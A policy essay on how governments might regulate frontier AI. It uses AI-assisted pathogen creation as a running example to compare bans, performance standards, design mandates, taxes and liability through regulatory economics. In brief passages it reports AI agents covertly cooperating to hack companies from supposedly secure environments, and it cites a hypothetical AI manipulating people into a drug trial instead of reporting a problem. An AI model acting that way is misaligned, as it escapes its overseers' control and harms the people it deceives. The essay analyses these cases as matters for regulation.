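# Choosing between bans, performance standards and design mandates for advanced AI

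## What kinds of rule can be written for advanced AI?

Instrument choice is a government's choice of which kind of rule or incentive to use to reach a goal. Economists and legal scholars have debated this choice for decades in cases such as car exhausts, oil pipelines and factory chimneys. A government that wants cleaner cars can ban some of them, set an emissions limit, or require particular equipment, and each approach has different drawbacks and can fail in different ways. Governments now face the same choice over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), made harder because nobody is sure how large the dangers are.

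### Frontier models and the harms people fear

Most proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise medical papers and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten such companies in the United States.

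People fear misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse means deliberately using a model to do damage, such as breaking into computer systems or running a fraud. In an accident, the model invents a fact or writes faulty code and somebody relies on it. Loss of control, the most speculative of these harms, means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for this. But that summer, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

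From here on, the example of misuse will be a model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat AI-enabled biological terrorism as a credible concern. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols in one study cited by Bengio and colleagues. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

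Some experts think most novices would still be unable to get the equipment and regulated materials and carry out the procedures. Early trials found little or no difference between people who had an AI model and people who had only the internet, but a later trial using models without safeguards found a substantial difference. The danger is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

Developers do not want to cause an epidemic, but they may still test too little because they would not bear all of the cost of one. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two more months of testing would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales and lower the expected damage from an outbreak by $100 million. The testing is worth five times its cost to society. But a developer that expects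 to pay only a tenth of any damage would save itself only $10 million by testing, so it releases the model without the extra testing. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that waits may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure between countries.

Several developers have adopted safeguards without any legal order, but on this argument they will still tend to do less than the public would want. A government could try to make them bear the missing cost through a tax or through liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Or it could regulate what they do directly.

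### Bans, performance standards and design mandates

A ban forbids an activity, product or capability, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. A performance standard requires a measured result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A design mandate prescribes specific features, materials or procedures, regardless of the result they produce.

*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with cars. A limit on exhaust emissions is a performance standard, and a carmaker can meet it with a cleaner engine, a filter or a battery. An order to fit a particular type of catalytic converter is a design mandate (the paper's term is "design standard"), and a carmaker with a cleaner engine must still buy the converter. An example of a ban in the same field would be a city closing its centre to diesel cars.

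A performance standard is harder to write than it sounds. Montgomery and colleagues, following an older analysis by Hemenway, divide it into a requirement in words (cars must not pollute the air), a criterion in numbers (a limit in grams per kilometre) and a test that shows whether a given car meets the criterion. For AI, the requirement is easy to write, since almost everybody agrees that a model should not help people make plagues, but the criterion and the test are difficult.

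### Means or ends, one cause or the whole problem

The literature has many other names for rules, and they overlap badly. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed sorting rules with two questions. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a study that the US pipeline regulator commissioned, adopted his scheme.

A rule can require a firm to take or avoid an action (a means rule) or to reach or avoid an outcome (an ends rule). It can also target a single contributor to the harm (a micro rule) or the harm itself (a macro rule). The American road safety agency, for example, has issued hundreds of vehicle standards on things like lighting and braking, each aimed at one contributor to crashes. Its fuel economy rule instead sets an average for a carmaker's whole fleet and leaves weight, engine size and shape to the carmaker.

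Two questions with two answers each give four cells.

| | Means: what the firm does | Ends: what comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro: one cause** | Design mandate. *Install a particular type of valve.* | Performance standard. *Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level.* |
| **Macro: the whole problem** | Management-based regulation. *Analyse the threats and run a safety programme.* | General duty. *Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards.* |

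Management-based regulation, in the lower row, requires a firm to find, plan for and control its own risks, subject to outside checks. It does not prescribe specific equipment, such as a valve, or set a limit, such as an emission level. A general duty, also in the lower row, is a broad obligation to avoid a harm, with no method or test specified. It works mainly through the penalty that follows when the harm occurs. Liability belongs in the same cell as the general duty.

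The fuel economy rule does not fit these categories perfectly. It is an ends rule about the whole problem, yet it has the number and the test that a general duty lacks. It also counts as macro only if the problem is fuel use. For someone concerned with climate change, cars are one cause among many.

People often call management-based rules "performance-based", and the scheme clears up this confusion, which matters a good deal for AI. The National Academies found that people use the label for two different cells of the grid, and point out that management rules are prescriptive in the ordinary sense because they "literally tell firms how to manage themselves". A law that requires developers to write a safety plan and follow it may be a good law, but calling it performance-based wrongly implies that developers must show a model is safe to some measured degree.

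The scheme has no separate category for bans. Its definitions of means and ends both include the word "avoid", so a ban on a particular technique is a micro-means rule and a ban on a particular result is a micro-ends rule. Coglianese and Crum treat bans roughly this way when they apply the scheme to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, but they set a complete ban on a technology apart. They compare it to a roadblock, and other fixed rules to guardrails along the road. The comparison is apt because a design mandate or performance standard lets an activity continue under certain conditions, while a complete ban stops it for as long as the ban lasts. In practice, though, a performance standard that no firm can meet also works as a ban.

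### One danger, five rules

The following examples show how a legislature might word each kind of rule against a model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

A ban could read: *No one may offer the public an AI model that assists with laboratory work on the pathogens in the annexed list.* This rule is easy to check, because an inspector can ask the model about a listed pathogen and any help it gives is a violation, no matter how much or to whom. But the rule also takes a useful tool away from hospital microbiologists and vaccine researchers, not just terrorists.

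A ban on a capability is in effect a performance standard with the limit set at or near zero. If a law forbids releasing any model able to guide a novice to a pathogen, an inspector has to find out what the model can do, and that takes a test with a pass mark. Campaigns for AI "red lines" tend to favor bans of this kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists assistance in producing weapons among the capabilities they single out, along with self-replication, deception and cyberattacks.

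A performance standard could read: *Before release, a developer must show in a controlled trial that its model raises novices' success rate on harmless stand-in laboratory tasks by no more than five percentage points compared with using only the internet.* The tasks are stand-ins because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a trial with real weapons work could break national security law or the treaties on biological weapons. If 10 of 100 novices succeed with the internet alone, the model passes if 14 of 100 succeed with it and fails if 17 do. The developer can choose how to meet the limit. The inspector checks only the trial: whether the participants resemble the people who might misuse the model, whether the tasks resemble the dangerous ones, and whether the developer released the model it tested.

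For a design mandate, the legislature has to pick the precautions. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists those in current use: filtering the training data, adjusting the model after its initial training, monitoring its use, controlling who gets access, and evaluating it before deployment. A mandate using two of these could read: *A developer must delete the documents on the regulator's pathogen list from its training data, and must run an approved filter on every question and answer.* An inspector who knows little biology can check the data records and whether the filter is on. But these checks don't show whether the model is dangerous. A developer could comply in full and still sell a model that pieces together a dangerous procedure from textbooks that aren't on the list.

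Management-based regulation makes the firm responsible for working out its own risks and how to control them, as in this rule: *A developer must work out how its models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, write a plan to prevent it, carry out the plan, and open its records to an outside auditor every year.* The inspector reads the analysis and the plan and compares them with what the staff actually do. This takes judgement and an understanding of the subject, because a thin plan can be as long as a thorough one.

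The general duty is the shortest kind of rule: *A developer must not let its models help anyone make a dangerous pathogen.* It gives inspectors no checklist to use before an incident. Investigators determine afterwards whether a model contributed and, if so, whose it was.

### Models, uses and companies

All of these texts refer to "a developer" or "a model", and a real statute must specify which ones it covers. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule for a category of products without a way to tell whether a product belongs to it. The choice of target is separate from the choice of rule, because a legislature can apply any of the five rules to a model, a use or a company.

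Rules for models usually rely on a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The threshold is a proxy for danger, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes all such thresholds as compromises between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this compromise works less well than it used to. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but that the bill almost certainly would not have covered. Developers had found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

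A rule about uses might forbid anyone to use an AI model to modify a listed pathogen without a licence. Such a rule would bind universities and drug companies but do little to stop the person in the example, who is already planning a crime. It also applies only after developers have trained the dangerous knowledge into the model, and users can seldom remove it. Rules about uses make more sense where the user is a lawful business and the harm depends on the setting, as with software that screens job applicants.

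Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and they argue that some dangers belong to no single model. A firm might own a very capable agent without knowledge of pathogens and a weak model with a lot of it, and the risk would come from combining the two. This is a good argument, but a spending threshold misses some sources of pathogen risk. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 specialised AI tools for biology. A university group developing such a tool on a modest grant would never come near the billion-dollar threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan set these narrow tools aside, which is reasonable in a proposal about frontier companies, but it means their threshold cannot fully address biological misuse.

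### Between the pure types

Few real rules match the definitions exactly. Montgomery and colleagues describe performance and design standards as the ends of a spectrum. The instruction "Be safe," which one of them often heard at the American aviation regulator, is at the far performance end. A court remarked in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is hardly different from requiring cars to have lights, though Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared may one day be cheaper. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, makes the general point that if firms have only one way to reach a required end, a rule that sets the end gives them no more freedom than a rule that sets the means.

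The pathogen rules can shift from one type to another in the same way. If only one brand of filter gets models through the novice trial, the performance standard amounts to an order to buy that filter. If the design mandate adds "or another measure that the developer shows to be as effective", it moves towards a performance standard and needs a test too. Governments also combine types. The National Academies study looked at pipelines in the United States and Canada and at offshore oil in American waters and the North Sea, and Coglianese reports that the regulators in every case used all four types.

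### Five facts on which the choice turns

The merits of each type of rule depend on the problem, the industry and the regulator, so general lists of them are not much use. For advanced AI, five facts largely determine those merits.

A performance standard is only as good as the test that measures the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites the reading of medical scans as a task where regulators could compare machines with people objectively, but adds that most human activities have no generally agreed metric. The novice trial falls between these cases because it produces a number, but only for stand-in tasks.

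A design mandate looks attractive where measurement is poor, but its success depends on how much the regulator knows about precautions. Bengio and colleagues report research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, but they also say that many safeguards in this field lack thorough testing. A regulator who mandates the wrong safeguard imposes it on every developer at once.

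The third fact is how much firms differ. Uniform rules suit industries whose firms are alike, and Coglianese and Crum rest much of their case against fixed rules on the variety of AI, which ranges from cancer screening to film recommendations. AI as a whole does vary that much, but the variety is less obvious among the few companies that train frontier models, which build similar products by similar methods. The argument may therefore be weaker for those companies than Coglianese and Crum suppose.

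The choice of rule also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An epidemic cannot be undone either. The harder the harm is to reverse, the weaker the case for a rule that takes effect only after the damage, such as a general duty with no other rules alongside it.

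Finally, a rule has to be enforceable, which means somebody must be able to detect a violation and act against the violator. This depends as much on who is regulated as on the kind of rule. A state can monitor a few large companies with large data centres fairly well if its staff understand what they are looking at. It can do much less about a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer, where a user can remove the safeguards and work offline. Enforcing even a simple ban there would require searching the computer.

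## Why limit an activity directly rather than tax it or leave it to the courts?

Bans, performance standards and design mandates all bind a developer regardless of the cost of complying. Under a tax, the developer pays for the danger it creates and decides how much is worth paying for. Liability works similarly, except that a court sets the amount after harm occurs. Many economists would try taxes or liability first, because a developer knows far better than any official what another month of testing would cost. It is less clear how much this advantage matters when the harm could be catastrophic.

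### Prices and quantities

Economists usually start from the model in *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974), in which a regulator can send a firm one simple message, either a price or a quantity. For AI, suppose precaution is measured in weeks of expert testing before release. The regulator can order ten weeks of testing, or it can pay the developer $10 million for each week it tests. Charging the developer $10 million for each week it skips would create the same incentive, so "price" here covers both taxes and subsidies.

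If the regulator knew everything, it would not matter whether it set a limit or a price. It would find the number of weeks at which one more week costs as much as the harm it prevents. It could then order that number or set the price at which the developer would choose it. One method can therefore be better than the other only because of what the regulator does not know. Weitzman thought economic theory gave little support to his fellow economists' general preference for prices. He pointed out that companies almost never use prices to run their internal affairs, and that Ford and General Motors had tried internal prices and gone back to ordinary planning.

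In the model, the regulator does not know exactly what testing costs the developer, and it can't change its decision for a while. If it orders ten weeks of testing, the developer tests for ten weeks whatever testing costs. If it sets a price instead, the developer tests for longer when testing is cheap and stops sooner when it is expensive. That flexibility saves money, but the regulator can't be sure how much testing it will get.

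Weitzman's formula weighs the saving against the risk:

**Δ = σ²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)**

Δ is the expected gain, in money, from using the best price instead of the best fixed quantity, so a price is better when Δ is positive. σ² is the variance of the developer's marginal cost, which measures how wrong the regulator is likely to be about the cost of one more week. C'' is the rate at which that marginal cost rises with each extra week. B'' is the rate at which the benefit of one more week changes, and it is negative because the early weeks catch the worst problems. The sign of Δ depends only on B'' + C'', so a fixed quantity is better than a price when the benefit of one more week falls faster than its cost rises.

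As an invented example, suppose the regulator's best estimate of the right amount is ten weeks, where another week costs $10 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. The true cost of a week is equally likely to be $1 million higher or lower than expected, so σ² = 1. Each further week costs $1 million more than the one before, so C'' = 1. If each further week prevents $4 million less harm than the one before (B'' = −4), the formula gives (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5, and a price does $1.5 million worse than an order. If each prevents only $250,000 less (B'' = −0.25), the formula gives (−0.25 + 1)/2 = +0.375, and a price does $375,000 better.

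| Benefits of testing | Cost of testing | Ideal weeks | Weeks under an order | Weeks under a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall steeply (B'' = −4) | High | 9.8 | 10 | 9 |
| Fall steeply (B'' = −4) | Low | 10.2 | 10 | 11 |
| Fall gently (B'' = −0.25) | High | 9.2 | 10 | 9 |
| Fall gently (B'' = −0.25) | Low | 10.8 | 10 | 11 |

Under a price, the developer moves a full week up or down because it considers only its own costs. If benefits fall steeply, the ideal move is only a fifth of a week, so the rigid order comes much closer to the ideal. If benefits fall gently, the ideal move is four-fifths of a week, so the price comes closer.

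Weitzman gives the extreme example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest aircraft but might bring the wrong number, and too few would be disastrous while any extra would be useless. It is better to order the right number, even if some airlines have high costs. The case for hard limits on dangerous AI is similar, because a small shortfall in precaution could do damage that far outweighs the money saved.

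A price also does better when there are several developers whose costs vary independently, because one developer's shortfall tends to offset another's surplus and the work shifts to whoever can do it cheaply. In Weitzman's simplest version with *n* similar firms, the formula changes only in that B'' is multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between the firms' costs. With five developers and unrelated costs, the steep case changes from −1.5 to +0.1, so a price becomes slightly better than a limit. With a correlation of 0.8, it changes only to −1.18. Frontier developers use similar methods and compete for the same chips and staff, so their costs probably move together, and having several of them does little to favor a price.

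### When uncertainty about harm matters

The formula contains no term for uncertainty about harm, the main unknown with AI, because that uncertainty affects both methods equally. The developer responds to its own costs and to the price, and neither depends on the true harm. If testing turns out to prevent twice as much harm as expected, the developer will have tested too little under the order and, on average, too little by the same amount under the price. *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) likewise found that taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights gave the same expected result when only the damage was uncertain. Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is therefore isn't, by itself, a reason to prefer a limit to a tax.

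The case for an order is stronger when the cost and benefit of precaution rise and fall together. Weitzman accounted for this in a footnote by subtracting from Δ the covariance between the marginal cost and the marginal benefit of precaution, divided by C''. When the covariance is positive, precaution tends to be expensive when it is most valuable, and a price leads the developer to cut back on it in those cases. In the example with gentle benefits, suppose the value of a week also turns out $1 million higher or lower than expected, always in the same direction as its cost. The covariance is then 1, and Δ falls from +0.375 to −0.625, so the order is now better. A negative covariance favors the price.

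*Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) revived this footnote after environmental economists had generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant for two decades. Greater uncertainty about benefits magnifies the effect of any correlation. If the regulator's error about harm is typically ten times its error about costs, a correlation of 0.1 between the two errors is enough to produce the reversal above.

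For ordinary pollution, it is hard to see a correlation between the cost of control and the harm prevented. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, note that a pollutant's effect on the human body has little to do with the engineering of filters. Frontier AI looks different. Much of the cost of delaying a model is lost sales, and a model that is an excellent laboratory assistant would lose more sales and could also give more help to someone making a pathogen. That suggests a positive correlation, which favours limits. Differences in testing skill weaken the correlation somewhat, since a developer with very good testers may find more problems per week at a lower cost. But the link between usefulness and danger is hard to avoid in a general-purpose model, and it is one of the better economic arguments for limiting AI directly.

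### Bans and cliffs

Weitzman's model fits AI badly in other respects. It compares small adjustments around a sensible middle amount of precaution, and assumes that such an amount exists because the first unit of precaution is worthwhile but the last is not. A complete ban is at the edge of the range, with total precaution and no activity. It makes sense if even the first unit of the activity does more harm than good. In that case a high enough tax would also stop the activity, so the formula doesn't help choose between the two, though a ban may be easier to enforce. Deciding whether to stop the activity at all requires a separate comparison of its total benefits and total risks.

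The formula also assumes that the benefits of precaution follow a smooth curve. The risk of catastrophe may instead jump at a threshold, such as the point at which a model can guide a novice to a pathogen. Near such a threshold, B'' is hugely negative and a fixed quantity is much better than a price. Weitzman discussed similar cases, such as the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, and wrote that in emergencies of this kind it is not worthwhile to "fool around" with prices.

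But this only works if the regulator knows roughly where the cliff is. Suppose the amount of testing needed to prevent a disaster is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 weeks. Each extra week then lowers the chance of disaster by the same five percentage points. The expected benefit is a straight line, so B'' is zero, and with the earlier costs Δ is +0.5. By the formula, a price is now the better choice, even though there is still a cliff. The risk of catastrophe therefore justifies a hard limit only if the regulator has some idea of where the danger begins or a reason to care about more than the average outcome.

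Weitzman observed that setting a price can be disastrous under a wider range of conditions than setting a quantity, and that uncertainty about how strongly a firm responds to a price adds to the advantage of setting a quantity. A planner who mostly wants to avoid very bad mistakes might therefore choose to set a quantity.

He also mentioned a practical difficulty that is acute for AI. A price must be attached to something measurable, and sometimes an inspector can check only whether a firm has done something, not how much. His example was an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby water. Measuring how much seeps into the ground is almost impossible, but an inspector can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Weeks of AI testing are easy to count, but a developer that earns $10 million for each week of testing has a strong incentive to test slowly.

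### A tax that follows the harm

The law and economics scholars Kaplow and Shavell think Weitzman's comparison is unfair to taxes because it assumes the same price for every unit, even though harm varies from unit to unit. A government could instead use a schedule, as it does for income tax, and set the charge at each level of activity equal to the harm at that level.

In the steep example, the schedule would set the value of a week of testing at $14 million at nine weeks, $10 million at ten and $6 million at eleven. A developer facing those rates would stop at 9.8 weeks if testing was expensive and at 10.2 if it was cheap, the ideal length in each case. The regulator could set this schedule without knowing the developer's costs, whereas to choose the best fixed limit it has to know both the harm and the range of possible costs.

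Kaplow and Shavell add that a limit is a tax schedule with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitively high rate beyond it, so the best tax schedule must be at least as good as any limit. When the harm is uncertain, the government should charge the expected harm, the average of the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. They show that a firm facing this charge will choose what a benevolent planner who knew its costs but not the true harm would choose. If costs and harm are correlated, the best schedule changes, but it still does better than a limit.

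Weitzman considered such tax schedules but set them aside as too complicated to draw up and understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people already look up their income tax in a table. They also argue that a government restricted to a single rate could correct it over time, because a firm's response to a tax reveals something about its costs. A limit yields no such information, because the firm complies whatever its costs. In theory, they seem to be right that there is no good reason to compare limits only with a flat tax.

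A power station can be taxed per tonne of sulphur dioxide, but it is much harder to say what quantity a tax on an AI model would be based on. Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes that the government can observe that quantity, which for a frontier model would be something like the increase in the chance of an epidemic. Computing power is easier to observe, but a tax on it would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one who uses the same amount. In effect, a good tax therefore needs the same measure of danger as a good performance standard.

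The right tax is even harder to set when the harm is unlikely. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the tax should be $100 million for a one in 10,000 chance of causing it and $1 billion for a one in 1,000 chance. Experts could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten or more. Kaplow and Shavell fairly reply that a regulator who sets a limit needs the same estimate and only makes it less visible. They acknowledge that their comparison leaves out administrative costs and politics, which may matter more here than the shape of the tax schedule. A regulator can set a limit based on a rough judgement that a model is too dangerous to release, but a $100 million tax requires a specific estimate, which the developer's lawyers will contest.

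### Judging a policy by its worst case

An expected-harm tax is the right tax for a regulator that cares about the average result. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asks what a regulator should do if it instead judges each policy by the worst result consistent with what it knows. Kang's examples include vaccines, opioids, firearms and pollution, but the model is not about AI. People in the model differ both in how much of a good they want and in how much harm or benefit each unit they consume causes. The regulator knows the pattern of demand and the average harm per unit across people, but not which people cause the harm. It can use any schedule of payments, including the flexible taxes that Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

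For harmful goods, the best policy under these conditions is a ceiling on how much each person may consume, with no tax below it. Suppose half the users consume one unit each, half consume ten, and the average user does $10 of harm per unit. If all users are equally harmful per unit, the harm averages $55 per person. If only the light users cause harm, at $20 per unit, it averages $10. If only the heavy users do, also at $20 per unit, it averages $100, and the regulator has to plan for this worst case. A ceiling of six units would cut it to $60 without affecting the light users. A tax that also discouraged the light users would make them worse off without reducing the worst-case harm, since the heavy users cause all of it.

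The result can change if the regulator knows something about who does the harm. If heavy users do more harm per unit, a ceiling is still best. If they do less, the worst remaining possibility is that everyone does the same harm per unit, so total harm depends on average consumption. The best policy is then a flat tax equal to the average harm, or $10 per unit in the example. When people can only use a thing or not use it, the ceiling becomes a choice between a ban and no rule. Kang works this out for vaccine mandates. By the same reasoning, a ban on a harmful product is best if the average harm exceeds the average benefit people would lose.

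A supplement to the paper applies the same reasoning to Weitzman's problem, in which a regulator is unsure of an industry's costs. Kang assumes that each unit of pollution avoided is worth the same as the last, which is the situation where Weitzman's formula favours a price. Yet a fixed quantity gives the best worst-case result, because the regulator has to allow for the possibility that precaution is most valuable exactly where the industry would do least of it. This is the most extreme form of the troublesome correlation. If the regulator knows that precaution tends to be cheap when it is valuable, a payment per unit is again the best policy.

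This answers the claim that a flexible tax always beats a limit, but only if one accepts the worst-case goal. Kang stresses this, describing the result as what a regulator would choose if it had little information and wanted a guarantee. Someone who thinks the worst case is very unlikely may reasonably decide that the guarantee isn't worth what is given up for it. Kang also finds that the case for simple limits depends partly on how extreme the unknown facts can be. If the regulator knows that no unit of a beneficial good can do more than a moderate amount of good, a two-tier subsidy replaces the minimum quantity.

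Kang's theorem is also hard to apply to AI misuse. A drug company might send a model millions of questions and harm nobody, while a terrorist might need only a few hundred. Heavy users would then do less harm per question, so the best policy under the theorem would be a flat tax on questions, which would hardly deter the terrorist. This result depends on the assumptions that everyone faces the same schedule and that the regulator cannot tell people apart. But a company that runs its own AI model can check who its customers are, which is more useful against misuse than any rule about quantities. The argument for a ceiling is stronger where nobody can identify the dangerous users.

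### What the courts can do

Unlike a tax, liability does not require anyone to estimate the harm in advance. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, observes that a tax never reflects everything that affects the expected harm, whereas a court only has to assess the harm that happened. However, some of those responsible never face a lawsuit, so Shavell proposes using liability fully and adding a tax to make up the shortfall.

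*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four things that determine the choice between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it would escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. All four apply to an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage with help from a model whose developer has $50 billion in assets.

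One argument for liability is that the developer usually knows more than the regulator. The developer knows how it trained the model and which safeguards slow the model down, so it can look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk, while a regulator may order something expensive and useless. This advantage is smaller than usual for pathogens, because a security agency may know more than any software company about what terrorists are trying to do and which step they find hardest. Both may also know very little about the central question of how likely an epidemic is.

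Liability fails most clearly when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the epidemic would cause $1 trillion of harm, and a safeguard costing $200 million would cut its chance from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But a developer with $50 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $25 million in expected payments, and a developer that cares only about money won't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance would help only if someone were willing to cover the full $1 trillion.

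The chance that the developer is never sued weakens the incentive further. After an epidemic, investigators might never find the person who started it, let alone that person's conversations with a model. The person may have used several models, or a private copy of an open-weight one. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that nobody could prove its part, the $25 million falls to $12.5 million. A court could ordinarily correct for this by doubling the damages, but that has no effect when the damages already exceed everything the firm owns.

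For most accidents, liability costs less to administer than direct limits, because courts act only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. For frontier AI the saving is modest because there are so few developers to inspect, and it is small compared with the harm at stake.

When a catastrophe would exceed the developer's assets, liability has some advantage because developers tend to know more about their risks than regulators do, and a small one because it costs less to administer. But the developer could not pay for all the harm and might escape suit, and both problems count heavily against liability. This fits Shavell's broader conclusion that liability suits typical accidents, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct constraints. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found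 that regulation alone does not reduce risk to the right degree either, because the regulator knows too little. It is generally best to use liability and regulation together.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Its rationale is that such harm could exceed what any individual victim or business using the model could absorb or insure. That is a good reason to move the cost to the developer, and strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but it would not make the developer richer, so the gap between $50 billion and $1 trillion would remain.

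Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system does a modest amount of harm in a way that could easily have ended in an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. The essay's example is a system that has trouble recruiting people for a risky drug trial and manipulates them into taking part instead of reporting the problem. If there were about a hundred such near misses for every trillion-dollar catastrophe, the court would have to add $10 billion in damages for each one, which the developer in the example could pay. This would work best for dangers that cause small accidents first, but an epidemic may come without warning. Courts would also have to judge how close a near miss came to disaster, which involves much the same guesswork as setting a tax.

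The most direct economic analysis of the problem is Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), which models products that partly run themselves, such as self-driving cars. In the model, both the AI and its human user can make mistakes that hurt other people, and the AI also brings an extreme risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. A court can still make the company pay for ordinary losses. Chen and Hua find that charging the company more than the actual loss can benefit society, even if the company then spends less on research, because the higher charge discourages it from giving the product too much autonomy.

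A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and safety research if the research reduces the AI's risks in general, but not if it is aimed specifically at the extreme risk. This is probably because research on the extreme risk does little to reduce the everyday losses that the company actually pays for. In the version of their paper in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability in that case.

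The distinction also applies to frontier models, though they differ from self-driving cars. Training that makes a model less likely to invent facts or write faulty code may pay for itself by reducing ordinary claims. A filter that blocks questions about listed pathogens prevents hardly any ordinary claims and annoys some paying customers. Liability gives a developer little reason to install such a filter, so a government that wants it, or the protection it is meant to provide, will probably have to require it.

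## When do performance standards work, and how have they failed?

A government that cares about the level of protection, but not how firms achieve it, will want a performance standard. President Clinton told US federal agencies to specify objectives where they could and leave the method to the firm, George W. Bush's regulatory office called performance standards "generally superior", and President Obama affirmed the preference, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. But the evidence for this preference is thin. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, also in The Regulatory Review, calls the supposed superiority largely theoretical. Some of the worst failures have involved exhaust limits, the usual classroom example of a performance standard.

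### What firms save

Supporters of performance standards point out that a firm knows its own business better than a regulator does. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two factories must each cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 100 tonnes a year. The first can do it with a chimney scrubber for $8 million or with cleaner fuel for $3 million. The second can fit a scrubber for $4 million, but cleaner fuel would cost it $9 million because it is far from any supplier. Under a performance standard, the first factory changes its fuel and the second fits a scrubber, and together they spend $7 million. If the regulator orders both to fit scrubbers, or both to use cleaner fuel, they spend $12 million for the same cut in emissions.

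A regulator could also get the cost down to $7 million by ordering each factory to use its cheaper method, but only if it knew all four costs, which the factories have little reason to reveal honestly. Under a performance standard, if an engineer finds a $2 million method next year, the factory can adopt it without waiting for a change in the law. The inspector also measures what the public cares about, the sulphur coming out of the chimney, rather than checking for a scrubber that may be broken.

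May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, treats most of the benefits of performance standards as hypotheses. He thinks more flexibility and lower costs for firms are fairly predictable. The cost to the government is less certain because measuring results can be expensive. Firms also have little incentive to do better than the limit.

The $5 million saving is also real only if both factories cut the full 100 tonnes. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) describes an early case in which a cheaper method turned out to be worse. In the mid-1970s, carmakers could meet the American limit on carbon monoxide with an air pump or, for about $50 less per car, by controlling the mixture of fuel and air more precisely. Chrysler fitted pumps to its 1975 cars for California, where the limit was stricter, and used the cheaper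 method elsewhere.

Chrysler's cars passed the federal test when perfectly tuned, but about 40% of nearly new ones failed a lenient inspection in Chicago. The screws that set the fuel-air mixture were so sensitive that a twentieth of a turn too far substantially raised carbon monoxide emissions. Mechanics had a reason to turn them because the engine ran more smoothly on a richer mixture. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually won a recall in court, but until then Chrysler had saved money partly by exposing people to more pollution.

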